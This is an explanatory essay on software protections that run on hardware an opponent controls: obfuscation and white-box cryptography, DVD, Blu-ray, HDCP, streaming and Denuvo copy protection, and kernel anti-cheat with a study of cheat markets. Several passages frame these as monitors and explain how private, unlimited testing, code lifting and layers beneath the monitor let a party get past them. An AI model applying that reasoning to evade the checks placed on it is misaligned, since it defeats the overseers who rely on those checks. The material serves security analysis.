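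Separately, a large quantum computer would break the assumption about algebraic groups. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several proposals meant to resist such machines. One from 2025 depends partly on a newly formulated problem, which calls for some caution because many earlier constructions failed when researchers closely examined their new assumptions.

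### Unlimited testing in private

Even if someone solved all of this and built a perfect, fast virtual black box, the holder of the copy could still run it and get the same answers as the original, because the definition requires this. The definition also sets no practical limit on the number of queries.

If a monitor misses one violation in 10,000 and a party's attempts are independent, the party needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of finding one that passes. That takes more than 57 years through a server that allows ten attempts a month, but less than 12 minutes on a laptop that runs ten checks a second. A party testing on the laptop then submits only the attempt that passed, so the operator never sees the thousands of failures that might have given it away.

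A program can't reliably count its own trials either, because whoever owns the machine can save a copy of the program before the first trial and restore it after each one.

Password checks withstand this kind of testing only if the password is hard to guess. An attacker with unlimited guesses has no practical chance of finding a random 128-bit password, but the same laptop would run through every four-digit PIN in 17 minutes. Most monitors are closer to the PIN, because they have to let nearly all ordinary activity through and they usually miss one violation in every hundred or thousand, rather than one in 2¹²⁸.

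Obfuscation can still force a tester to search for a detector's weak points by trial and error instead of finding them in the code. Such a search can take many times more queries than an informed one, as in the later watermark contest. The extra queries matter a great deal when an operator limits how many the tester can make, but when the tester owns the detector, they may add only a few minutes of computing time.

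### Hiding a key in plain sight

The secret in a monitor's code may be a cryptographic key, which is smaller than a whole decision rule. A monitor on the user's machine might sign its reports with a key so that the operator's server can tell real reports from forged ones. A user who extracts the key can sign anything. White-box cryptography, which began with work by Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002), aims to hide a key inside a program that an opponent controls.

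They observed that an ordinary cipher program has its key in memory at some point, where anyone who controls the machine can find it. They instead blended the key into the tables that the program uses to encrypt, so that the key never appears on its own. They did this for AES, the most widely used standard cipher, and in *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications* for DES, an older cipher, with copy protection as the intended use.

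The AES version was broken after about two years. *Revisiting the BGE Attack on a White-Box AES Implementation* (De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel, 2013) describes an attack, published by Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi in 2004, that extracted the key with a work factor of 2³⁰, or roughly a billion steps. Trying every 128-bit key would take up to 2¹²⁸ steps. Later researchers, including De Mulder and colleagues, made the attack faster.

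Public contests called WhibOx have tested newer designs since 2017. Some participants post programs with a hidden key, and others try to extract it. The contests let designers keep their methods secret because, according to the organisers, some companies prefer home-made designs that rely on secrecy for their security over published academic ones.

In the 2017 contest, attackers broke all 94 entries, most of them within a day. *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020) reports that attackers extracted the keys from every entry in both the 2017 and 2019 contests within a few days to several weeks, but other researchers report that some of the 2019 entries survived every attack. In 2021 the organisers switched from AES to ECDSA, a standard digital signature scheme, and they kept to signatures in 2024. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) reports that every 2021 entry was broken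 within two days.

A few days of protection may be enough for a key that the maker replaces every hour, but it's very little for one that has to last as long as the product. The results also don't transfer directly to monitors. Contest attackers know which standard cipher they face, which gives them a starting point they wouldn't have with a custom-built monitor. But contest attackers have to recover the exact key, whereas someone trying to get past a monitor may need only a rough idea of how it works.

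Even a key that nobody can extract may be of limited use. *How Not to Protect Your IP* warns that a design that only prevents extraction "might not offer any security at all", because an attacker can copy the entire program and use it in place of the key. This attack is called code lifting and, like private testing, requires no understanding of the code.

### How long it takes people to read protected code

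Most obfuscation in use has no mathematical guarantee, and its makers mainly hope to slow attackers down. A few researchers have measured how much it delays them.

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students. The students worked on two Java programs of just over 1,000 lines each, a racing game and a chat client. They had to answer questions about how the code worked and then alter it, for instance so that the car never ran out of fuel. Some received ordinary code, some code with random names, and some code with misleading extra branches.

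Random names slowed people down. Among 22 doctoral students, the average time for a correct answer about the code rose from 4.8 to 12.5 minutes, and for a successful alteration from 4.5 to 9.9 minutes. They completed 33 of 38 alterations on ordinary code and 24 of 40 on renamed code. The misleading branches tripled the length of the programs but had a smaller effect. In the experiment that compared them with ordinary code, a successful alteration took 8.6 minutes instead of 5.6, and the share of successes didn't fall.

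Averages can mislead because one attacker who succeeds can share the result with everyone else. Ceccato and colleagues call this "break once run everywhere" and therefore also compared the fastest successes. On one task, the quickest doctoral student needed ten minutes with renamed code and one minute without. But on four of the eight tasks, the quickest person with renamed code was at least as fast as the quickest with ordinary code. Luck explains some of this, since the groups were small and made up of different people, but renaming that doubles the average time does not necessarily double the best attacker's time.

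Other techniques may do better. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) found that, in a student experiment with two C programs, disguising a program's data cut successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of short functions. The students were right 40% of the time on ordinary code and 31% of the time on code with both random names and a disguised order of steps. Their average response time rose from 140 seconds to about 200. Each version received roughly 120 answers, so the margin of error on the nine-point gap is about 12 points, and the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

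Disguising the order of steps seemed to hurt accuracy more than renaming did, the reverse of what Ceccato and colleagues had found for control flow and names. The difference may come from the tasks, because names help a person find the right place in 1,000 lines of code but matter less to someone tracing a function of a dozen lines. If so, the ranking of obfuscation methods depends on what the attacker is trying to do, and a designer has to know that before choosing one.

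Professionals are more realistic test subjects than students, but studies of them are much rarer. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, 2017) analysed reports by professional testers who had attacked protected industrial programs. Besides studying the code, the testers chose and customised tools, and they worked around some protections instead of defeating them, so even a protection that doubles reading time is no help when an attacker can avoid reading the protected code.

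Schrittwieser's survey of 571 papers found that such studies are rare. Only 20 papers included experiments with people, and five of those experiments lasted at least a full working day. Among 248 papers that built an obfuscation for legitimate software, 79% measured its effect on the program's speed or size, but 37% didn't measure its strength. Only seven of the 571 papers both proposed a new technique and tested how an opponent might adapt to it.

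These gaps make it hard to tell whether published research overstates or understates the protection that obfuscation provides. Techniques that nobody has seriously attacked may be weaker than they look. But researchers usually test one technique at a time and rarely have access to the leading commercial products, which combine several.

### When a language model does the reading

All the timings above are for people. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested language models on compiled programs that various tools had obfuscated before, during or after compilation. Models trained to reason at length coped well even with severe obfuscation, and reasoning ability and knowledge of the field mattered more than model size.

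The benchmark measures how well models recover readable code, which is only one step in defeating a protected program, but it still weakens the economic case for obfuscation. A developer who expects a protection to hold for six months is making assumptions about how many skilled people will try to break it and what their time costs. Someone can run many copies of a model at once, at any hour, for much less than a specialist's wage, so an estimate based on human analysts may be far too long.

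## Copy protection on devices the user owns

Film studios and game publishers have relied on hidden keys and obfuscated code for decades, against opponents with far more time than the students in the experiments. Their copy protection includes a kind of monitor, a program on the customer's device that checks whether the customer may play a film or start a game on that machine and blocks it if not.

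Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third person who lacks the key. In copy protection, the person receiving the message is also the person it must be protected from. A studio that sells an encrypted film must also supply the key, because the customer can't watch without it. The customer's device then holds the film, the key and the program that decrypts the film. The studio wants the device to use the key to play the film but not to copy it, yet the customer owns the device.

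Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that enforces conditions of use. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) recounts how computer companies told the music industry that DRM was impossible on a general-purpose computer and that the industry needed a new business model. The music industry insisted on DRM anyway.

Makers of PC software had run into the problem in the 1980s. Hobbyists removed the checks from programs and competed to publish the stripped versions first. Even paying customers often used these versions, because they were easier to back up and more reliable. Anderson concludes that such schemes always fail eventually unless some critical piece of the program stays where the user can't copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on a server. A film studio can't do this, because the customer has to receive the whole film.

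### DVDs: a shared secret with no replacement

Hollywood refused to release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the electronics industry added the Content Scrambling System (CSS) at the last minute before the format appeared in 1996. Each disc held about 400 encrypted copies of its film's key, and each licensed manufacturer had a player key that decrypted one of them. All the players from one manufacturer could share a key, so CSS had the same weakness as the French army's code dictionary.

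The cipher was also weak. The designers limited its keys to 40 bits, or about a trillion possibilities, to comply with US export rules. According to Anderson, poor design reduced the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs.

The industry could leave a leaked player key off future discs, but that would stop every honest owner of the same player from watching new films, and the cipher's weakness soon exposed other player keys too. The industry couldn't replace the cipher either, because the players people already owned had no way to receive a new one.

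The studios went to court instead and won injunctions against people who had put DeCSS online. Opponents responded by printing the code on T-shirts and setting it to music. Norway prosecuted Johansen, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

Player manufacturers had their own reason to weaken the system. The studios wanted players to reject discs from other parts of the world, but customers preferred players that let them turn this restriction off. Anderson writes that every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, to attract those customers while Hollywood went after the maker of the most insecure one. The licensing rules also did not allow an open-source player, so Linux users had to break CSS or give up watching DVDs on Linux.

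Makers of DVD software for PCs had to obfuscate their code. Intel paid Anderson's group at Cambridge to attack a prototype for two weeks, and the group got about halfway to breaking it. Intel then boasted to its customers that Cambridge couldn't break it. Johansen later broke the code after a month's work, so the two-week test had been a poor guide to how well it would withstand a longer attack.

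The DVD business survived after its copy protection was broken. By 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVDs. Copying them was possible but inconvenient, since sending one film to a friend over a home connection took hours.

### Blu-ray: keys that the licensor can revoke

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and their defunct rival HD DVD, was meant to be repairable after a leak. Each player has its own set of keys, and if those keys leak, the organisation that licenses AACS can make future discs unplayable on that player without affecting the others.

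Anderson describes how a pay-television system called Eurocrypt efficiently shut out one device among millions. AACS uses a related but more refined method. The devices are arranged as the leaves of a tree that splits in two at every level. Each fork has a key, and each device knows the keys on the path from its leaf to the root. If one device leaks its keys, the operator replaces every key on its path. At each fork on that path, the operator encrypts the new key twice, once for each of the two branches below. At the last fork, it encrypts the key only once, for the leaked device's neighbour.

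A tree with 24 levels has room for 2²⁴ devices, or about 16.8 million. Shutting out one of them takes

2 × 24 − 1 = 47

messages. This fits Anderson's figure of fewer than 50 messages for ten million customers. Without the tree, the operator would need a separate message for nearly every customer.

People first broke AACS through software players for PCs, which had to keep their keys in the memory of a machine the user controlled. They began publishing keys around the end of 2006, within a year of the first discs. The licensing organisation revoked the leaked keys in April 2007, and owners of the affected programs had to update them to play new films. By mid-May, people were reporting that they had extracted the new keys, about a week before the first discs with those keys went on sale.

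If copy protection is renewed with a new version every R weeks and opponents need B weeks to break each version, the protection holds for about B/R of the time, or always if B is larger than R. With a new version every 13 weeks and opponents who need one week, it holds for about 8% of the time.

Even fast key renewal protects only discs released afterward. Discs already sold can still be decrypted with the old keys, and a film that someone has already decrypted can be played without a key.

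### HDCP: when the master key leaks

A protected film also has to travel from the player to the screen, and someone could record it on the way. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the signal in the cable. It was meant to let any licensed player work with any licensed television, even if the two had never been connected before and neither had internet access.

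The licensing authority keeps a secret square table of numbers, M, which is symmetric, meaning that its rows and columns are the same. Each device has a public identifier, which is a list of 40 zeros and ones. A player with identifier u receives the secret key Mu, and a television with identifier v receives Mv. The devices swap identifiers, and each combines the other's identifier with its own secret key. Because M is symmetric,

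v · (Mu) = u · (Mv),

so both arrive at the same number and can use it to encrypt the film. A device on a revocation list, which new discs can carry, gets no signal.

The scheme is elegant, but it derives all the keys from one table, M, by simple addition. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that the secrets of about 40 devices would be enough to determine M. The design was therefore safe only if attackers extracted keys from fewer devices than that and nobody leaked the table itself.

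In September 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. Anyone who has it can calculate a valid key for any identifier, including that of a popular television. Revocation stops working because blocking the forgery would also block the honest owners of that television. AACS can survive the loss of one player's keys, but HDCP had no defence against the loss of the master key, from which all its device keys were made.

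The leak probably didn't increase film copying much, since copying a film from the disc was already easier than copying it from the cable. The repair was a new generation of HDCP based on standard public-key cryptography. Older equipment couldn't use it, so some people who had bought early 4K televisions found that their sets couldn't show protected 4K films.

### Pay television: a cheap part that can be swapped

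Satellite broadcasters put the expensive equipment for unscrambling pictures in a set-top box and the secrets in a smart card, which subscribers slid into the box. If pirates broke the system, the broadcaster could post every subscriber a new card without replacing the boxes.

In the mid-1990s, pirates sold clones of each new card within months of its release. A new card cost several dollars per subscriber and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters didn't want to replace cards more than once a year. If clones appear after three months and new cards come every twelve, the protection holds only a quarter of the time. By the middle of 1995, Sky, the main satellite broadcaster in the UK, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

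Broadcasters found ways to combat piracy between card issues. They could send small programs over the air that ran on genuine cards but gave wrong results on clones. They also learned to build spare security features into each card and activate them later, so pirates who had copied everything the card did at release would still have an incomplete copy.

Anderson explains that broadcasters did best to let a pirate win customers and drive competing pirates out of business before switching off the pirate's cards. Customers who had just paid for a card that stopped working wouldn't trust that seller again. But a broadcaster that waited too long let the pirate earn enough money to become a lasting problem. Game companies face a similar choice when they time their ban waves.

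Broadcasters eventually moved secret algorithms into the card's hardware, after which only a handful of laboratories could copy one. The industry hired many of these laboratories as consultants and watched the rest. It also pursued the sellers of copied cards. Chris Cary, who had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's cards, went to prison after Sky brought a private prosecution. He escaped from an open prison and fled to New Zealand, where Sky's detectives found him.

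Pay television probably did better than discs partly because broadcasts such as football matches lose most of their value once they're over, and a viewer whose card has been disabled misses the next one. Once someone decrypts a film on a disc, it stays decrypted. Monitors are more like pay television in this respect, because a party that got past yesterday's version still has to get past today's.

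### Streaming: software and hardware grades

A streaming service adds a check by its own server. Each time a viewer presses play, the device requests a licence, which contains the key to the film and rules about its use. The server can refuse if the subscription has lapsed or if the device is known to leak keys. Unlike revocation on a disc, a refusal covers the whole catalogue, including old films. But if the server grants the licence, the device still has to hold the key.

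The protection on the device comes in grades. In Google's Widevine system, level 3 relies on software alone and uses obfuscated code to hide the keys. Level 1 decrypts and processes the video in an isolated part of the device's hardware that the ordinary operating system can't read. Microsoft's PlayReady makes a similar distinction. Services commonly reserve their highest-resolution video for devices with hardware protection, so someone who breaks the software-only protection gets a less valuable copy.

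The software grade has a long history of breaks and repairs. Microsoft's earlier system for Windows kept its key-handling code in a component that Windows updates could replace and hide in a different place each month. In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had broken Widevine's level 3. Google can send out new software after such a break. Hardware is harder to break but harder to repair, because a flaw in a chip may last as long as the device. The service may then have to choose between tolerating the leak and cutting off honest owners.

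Good copies of new streaming films and series still reach pirate sites, often within hours. Meanwhile, the grades restrict who can make a player. Browsers have needed Google's software since 2017 to show services such as Netflix, and in 2020 Google stopped supplying it to open-source browsers. Anderson notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted this while the web's standards body was debating the technology.

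### Denuvo: protection that buys time

Publishers add Denuvo Anti-Tamper to PC games mainly to protect the first weeks of sales, when a heavily advertised game makes most of its money. The software, made by an Austrian subsidiary of the security company Irdeto, obfuscates parts of the game, ties each installation to the hardware of a particular PC, and periodically contacts a server.

According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the first version of Denuvo, in 2014, held for about a month, which was already unusually long. An upgrade then gave publishers about a year and a half of protection, but by October 2017 that advantage was gone. Schneier (2017), in *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, called Denuvo probably the best system for protecting games and said it was "regularly cracked within a day".

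Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation in 2018, and crackers again needed weeks or months for each game until they fully broke that version in 2019. Denuvo was most effective from 2020 to 2025, when most protected games stayed uncracked and the rest were usually cracked long after release. Apparently only two people were still working on cracking it.

Denuvo's latest setback began in December 2025, when a group demonstrated a new kind of bypass. It uses a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, to answer Denuvo's checks. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, so it depends on what the layers beneath it report. The bypass leaves the game mostly intact, whereas a traditional crack changes the game's code to remove the protection. The protection on *Resident Evil Requiem*, a major 2026 release, lasted one hour.

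Players who use these bypasses take a serious risk because they have to turn off important Windows security features and give a stranger's software control over the entire computer. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that traditional cracks remained popular because they don't require this.

Irdeto promised a technical response at the end of March 2026. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* quotes an Irdeto spokesman as saying that the company was working on updated versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down. It also reports crackers' claim that they had bypassed Denuvo in every game that uses it, except those for virtual-reality headsets.

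In September Denuvo also went to court, suing an anonymous cracker known as voices38 over 26 games. Van der Sar knew of no earlier case in which the company had sued a cracker in the United States. Denuvo doesn't own the games, so it sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law that forbids circumventing copy protection. The cracker replied, "Everything will continue as normal" (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026).

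The lawsuit seems to have had more effect on people it didn't name. Two weeks later, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that a group behind many of the bypasses had shut down, after a member cited legal action as a concern. Tagliaferri's *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (2026) reported that cracks from other sources continued.

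Denuvo is suing voices38 but still doesn't know who is behind the name. Sobiraj (2026) reported in *Denuvo versus voices38* on 28 November that Reddit had refused to provide information and that data from Discord and the game store Steam had not identified the defendant. Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March 2027, while voices38 continued to release cracks.

### What an early break costs a publisher

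William Volckmann estimated how much a delay is worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*. The sample was 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann used the number of user reviews and players as stand-ins.

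Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of cracks to estimate their effect on sales. If one game is cracked in its second week and a similar one in its tenth, comparing their sales in the weeks between shows how much the early crack reduced sales. heise's *Games* reports that the timing was unrelated to a game's price or user ratings, which makes the comparison more believable. Simply comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead. If crackers targeted the most popular games first, for instance, cracked games might sell better than uncracked ones even if piracy did great harm.

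A crack in the first week cost about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After twelve weeks a crack made practically no difference, because most of the sales had already happened. (News summaries disagree about the average loss. Slashdot gives 19%, while heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%.)

If a game would otherwise earn $50 million, a crack in the first week would reduce its revenue by about $10 million, and a crack after six weeks by about $2.5 million. Preventing a crack for those six weeks would therefore be worth roughly $7.5 million, minus Denuvo's fees and any sales lost because of the protection itself.

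The estimate has several weaknesses. Reviews and player counts track sales only roughly, and the share of buyers who write a review may change when a game's protection becomes controversial. Crackers may also choose games for reasons that price and ratings don't capture, such as the size of the advertising campaign. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can't show how many customers refused to buy a game because of it. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research there suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it.

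The sample also ends before the hypervisor bypasses appeared. A same-day bypass that many players are afraid to install may cost a publisher less than a same-day crack that anyone can use, but Volckmann's data can't show whether it does.

Still, the results support a compromise between publishers and their customers. Volckmann concludes that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at little cost. Some have removed it from older games, including *Monster Hunter: World* and *Resident Evil Village*. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Denuvo charges by the month or by activation, in which case removing it would also save money.

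### One break for everyone

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman of Microsoft, examines what "break once run everywhere" means for the sale of films, music and software. The paper uses "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from websites to discs passed between friends.

Biddle and colleagues assumed that some users will always be able to get any widely sold work into a form that people can copy, that users will copy works if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to one another. Protection therefore has to stop everyone, because a copy from one successful person can reach all the rest. They expected the darknet, their name for the networks people use to share copies, to survive both technical and legal attacks. They advised sellers to compete with it on price and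 convenience, and warned that stronger protection could make the legal product less attractive.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the argument is and where it can weaken. Suppose that each skilled attacker has a 10% chance per month of breaking a particular game, independently of the others. With 50 attackers, the chance that the game survives its first three months is

0.9¹⁵⁰,

or about one in seven million. With only two attackers, it is 0.9⁶, or 53%. This may explain much of Denuvo's success between 2020 and 2025. One break would still have served everyone, but hardly anyone was trying to make it, and each game took them a long time. The hypervisor method removed that advantage, because much of the work carried over from one game to the next.

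A method of breaking copy protection helps only the people willing to use it. In the 1990s, some pay-television viewers published the keys that unscrambled current programmes. Anderson calls this a minor nuisance, because few people wanted to buy or build the adapter needed to use the keys.

Streaming is a harder case for the argument, because hundreds of millions of people pay for subscriptions even though, as Biddle and colleagues predicted, copies of nearly everything are available. Copy protection alone can't explain this, since it doesn't keep the copies off the internet. Licensing explains part of it, because services pay studios and record companies for large catalogues that customers can search in one place. Convenience also matters, since a subscription works on a television, a phone and a tablet, and the viewer doesn't have to worry about malware.

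The law makes unauthorized copying less convenient. Napster, which let people find and share music files, attracted tens of millions of users before lawsuits shut it down in 2002. Other networks replaced it, some without a central server that a court could close, and the music industry then sued individuals. In 2007 an American jury ordered one woman to pay $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 each. Such cases made file sharing riskier, but Anderson also describes law firms, notably in Sweden, that demand large payments from families over what their children have supposedly shared.

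Music provides a rough comparison with film. Apple announced in January 2009 that it would sell all the songs in its store without copy protection, and people kept buying them. No major film service has tried the same thing, because the studios generally make copy protection a condition of their licences. Even if copy protection doesn't stop a skilled pirate, it may still stop a subscriber from saving a hundred films during a free trial and then cancelling, though no one knows how much revenue that protects.

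Defenders of copy protection have a real grievance. In 1976 Bill Gates complained that fewer than 10% of microcomputer owners had paid for Microsoft's programming language, and asked who would write good software for nothing. Volckmann's estimate suggests that delaying a break in the protection by a few weeks can be worth millions for a single game. Publishers pay for Denuvo's protection to last through the launch, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it lasts forever.

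Critics reply that copy protection causes problems for paying customers but not for pirates, who get a version without it. Denuvo limits how many machines a customer can activate, and a game that still has it may become unplayable if the activation servers close. Players have also long complained that it slows games down, which Denuvo denies. The worst case was probably in 2005, when some Sony music CDs installed hidden software on customers' PCs to prevent copying. Microsoft classified the software as malware and removed it.

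Critics can also point to industries that misjudged how copying would affect them. English publishers feared that lending libraries would destroy their sales, but the number of frequent readers grew from 80,000 in 1800 to five million in 1850, and sales grew too. Film studios had similar fears about video rental, but it created a market for cassettes. These examples don't prove that all copying is good for sales, and unlike a library book, a copied game doesn't have to be returned.

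Game publishers can also run an important part of a game on their own servers. The program on the player's PC is then of little use without an account, so they can give it away for free. A stolen copy matters much less to them than a player who alters the program to see through walls or aim automatically.

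## Anti-cheat software on the player's computer

Cheats for shooting games work because the player's PC holds information such as opponents' positions in its memory, where another program on the PC may be able to read it. Many newer aiming cheats also imitate human aim so that other players and statistical checks are less likely to detect them.

Game companies install anti-cheat software alongside the game to find such programs.

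### Files, memory and other programs

Anti-cheat software usually checks the game's files by computing a short fingerprint of each one and comparing it with a list of correct fingerprints. This detects edited files, but a cheat can instead read or alter the game's memory while it runs. The software therefore also checks that memory during play and tries to stop other programs from accessing it.

Anti-cheat software has to inspect more than the game itself. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (Dorner and Klausner, 2024) describes what four widely used products inspect. One of them, BattlEye, lists the running programs and open windows, compares memory with patterns from known cheats, and looks for network connections to cheat sellers, which cheats often need to confirm that the customer has paid. If BattlEye's server receives a suspicious report, it sends more scanning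 modules to the PC to collect further information.

Another product, Easy Anti-Cheat, combines serial numbers and other details of the PC into an identifier that companies use for hardware bans. All four products also obfuscate their own code.

### Why it moved into the kernel

Windows runs programs at two levels of privilege. Games, browsers and other ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs permission to access another's. The core of the operating system and the drivers that operate hardware run in kernel mode, where they share memory and face few restrictions.

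An anti-cheat program in user mode has no more privileges than the cheat it is looking for. It also relies on Windows for the list of running programs, which a cheat in the kernel could falsify. An anti-cheat program in the kernel can inspect every program directly and block attempts to read the game's memory. Cheat sellers can't easily run their own code in the kernel, because 64-bit versions of Windows since Vista normally load only signed drivers.

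Some cheat developers got around this by exploiting flaws in legitimate drivers that Microsoft had signed, as Collins and colleagues describe. Anti-cheat companies now keep lists of these drivers and block them. A player who has one for an innocent reason may have to remove it before playing.

Most kernel anti-cheats start when the game does, and a cheat already in the kernel may by then have removed the evidence of how it got in. An anti-cheat that starts with Windows can check each later driver as it loads. Riot Games, which makes the shooter *Valorant*, designed its Vanguard anti-cheat this way in 2020. A player who turned Vanguard off had to restart the computer before playing again.

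Even a monitor that starts with Windows depends on whatever ran before it, just as Denuvo depended on the layers beneath it, so some companies also require hardware features that check the start-up process.

*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) reproduces ratings by Lehtonen, who gave kernel drivers 3 out of 4 for resistance to tampering. The other methods that run on the player's PC, including file checks and memory obfuscation, scored 1 or 2. These scores are Lehtonen's judgements, not measurements. Testing how well the products work takes experiments on real games.

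### Eighty cheat shops and fourteen tests

The best public measurements come from a 2024 study by Collins and colleagues at the universities of Birmingham and Warwick. They examined the defences and the market for cheats, reasoning that a strong defence should raise the prices sellers charge.

The 80 cheat-selling sites in the study were mostly in Europe and North America. Cheats typically cost between $10 and $240 a month, and customers could often pay by credit card. To estimate revenue, the researchers multiplied each site's monthly visits by its average price and the share of visitors who buy something. They assumed this share was between 0.7% and 4%, as in ordinary online shops, and estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and revenue of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

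The wide range comes entirely from the assumed share of buyers. A payment company's records in a court case showed that one site sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months, but the model's highest estimate for that site and period was 3,699. The total also leaves out Asian sites, private sales and free cheats, so it may well be too low.

Lawsuits against cheat sellers have had mixed results. A German court sided with one seller, but Blizzard, the maker of *Overwatch*, later won $8 million from the same seller in the United States, where the seller didn't defend itself. Bungie sued several sites over cheats for *Destiny 2*. All of them stayed in business, selling cheats for other companies' games, but only one still sold a cheat for *Destiny 2*.

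In late 2023 the researchers ran their 14 tests on the 11 games. Some tests checked whether the anti-cheat detected an altered file, harmless code inserted into the game, a common analysis tool, or an unauthorised driver in the kernel. The researchers ran each test in the game's menu and during play, and waited up to two full matches for a response. They then ranked the games by how many tests the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it punished the player.

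For 37 days, they also recorded what sellers reported about their cheats on status pages. The table gives the ranking and each game's mean uptime, the average share of time that its cheats were working, according to nine sales sites.

| Game | Where the anti-cheat runs | Strength rank | Cheats tracked | Mean uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 17 | 50.0% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 29 | 69.8% |
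| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 9 | 87.7% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 4 | 16 | 83.3% |
| The Finals | Kernel | 5 | 17 | 83.4% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 10 | 73.8% |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 7 | 25 | 77.2% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 15 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 9 (tied) | 11 | 86.2% |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 9 (tied) | 1 | 100% |
| Battlefield 1 | Almost nothing on the PC | 11 | 3 | 98.0% |

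The top five anti-cheats all run in the kernel, but kernel access alone doesn't make an anti-cheat strong. *Warzone*'s product runs there and still detected none of the tests that involved the kernel. *Overwatch 2* ranked above two kernel products without using the kernel, partly because it bans accounts for lighter offences and requires a new phone number for each new account. In inspection-game terms, it made up for weaker detection with a larger penalty.

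The researchers converted the ranking to a scale and compared it with prices on 21 sites. Strength had a correlation of 0.948 with average price, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Its correlation with uptime was −0.765, so cheats for games with stronger defences tended to be unavailable more often. Popularity had almost no correlation with price, at −0.101.

### What the correlations can support

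Every game in the study had cheats on sale, including *Valorant*. For ten of the 11, at least one tracked cheat was up for the whole 37 days, and the exception was *Rainbow Six Siege*, not *Valorant*. A low average matters much less to a customer who is willing to switch sellers. If 17 cheats each worked half the time, independently of one another, all of them would be down at once only about one time in 131,000. (Outages aren't really independent, since one game update can disable several cheats together.)

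Eleven games is also a small sample. If they were a random selection, the margin of error would put the correlation with price between 0.81 and 0.99, which is strong at either end, and the correlation with uptime between −0.94 and −0.31. The correlation between popularity and price could be anywhere from −0.66 to 0.53, so popularity could still have a moderate effect on price.

The uptime result depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six games ranked third to eighth, the pattern is nearly reversed. Cheats for *Battlefield 2042*, the strongest of the six, have the highest uptime, and cheats for *Warzone*, the weakest, have the lowest. The figure for *Team Fortress 2*, at the bottom of the ranking, comes from a single cheat.

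The correlation with price is much stronger, but it is based on the average cheat price for each game. The researchers switched to averages after finding that differences between sites obscured the pattern in individual prices. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove noise, but it also tends to produce higher correlations. The relationship between price and defence is likely to be far looser for individual cheats.

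Cheat sellers' status pages are a questionable source for uptime. Sellers benefit from claiming that their cheats work, although those who hide a detection will soon get bad reviews from banned customers. Delayed bans can also make a cheat look safe after the game company has detected it.

The study left out checks on the companies' servers, which matter most for games such as *Battlefield 1* and *Counter-Strike 2*. It also didn't run real cheats, so it didn't count an anti-cheat's ability to recognise particular cheats on sale. The strength ranking therefore measures only part of each game's defence.

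The correlation also doesn't show that stronger software caused the higher prices. Companies may invest more in anti-cheat for games whose players will pay a lot to cheat, which could explain part of the correlation. Some of the study's other observations do support a direct effect. Half of the tracked cheats for *The Finals* went down within a day of one update. After a later update that mentioned anti-cheat changes, five cheats were offline for two to seven days. The updates seem to have caused these outages, but the sellers repaired the cheats within a week.

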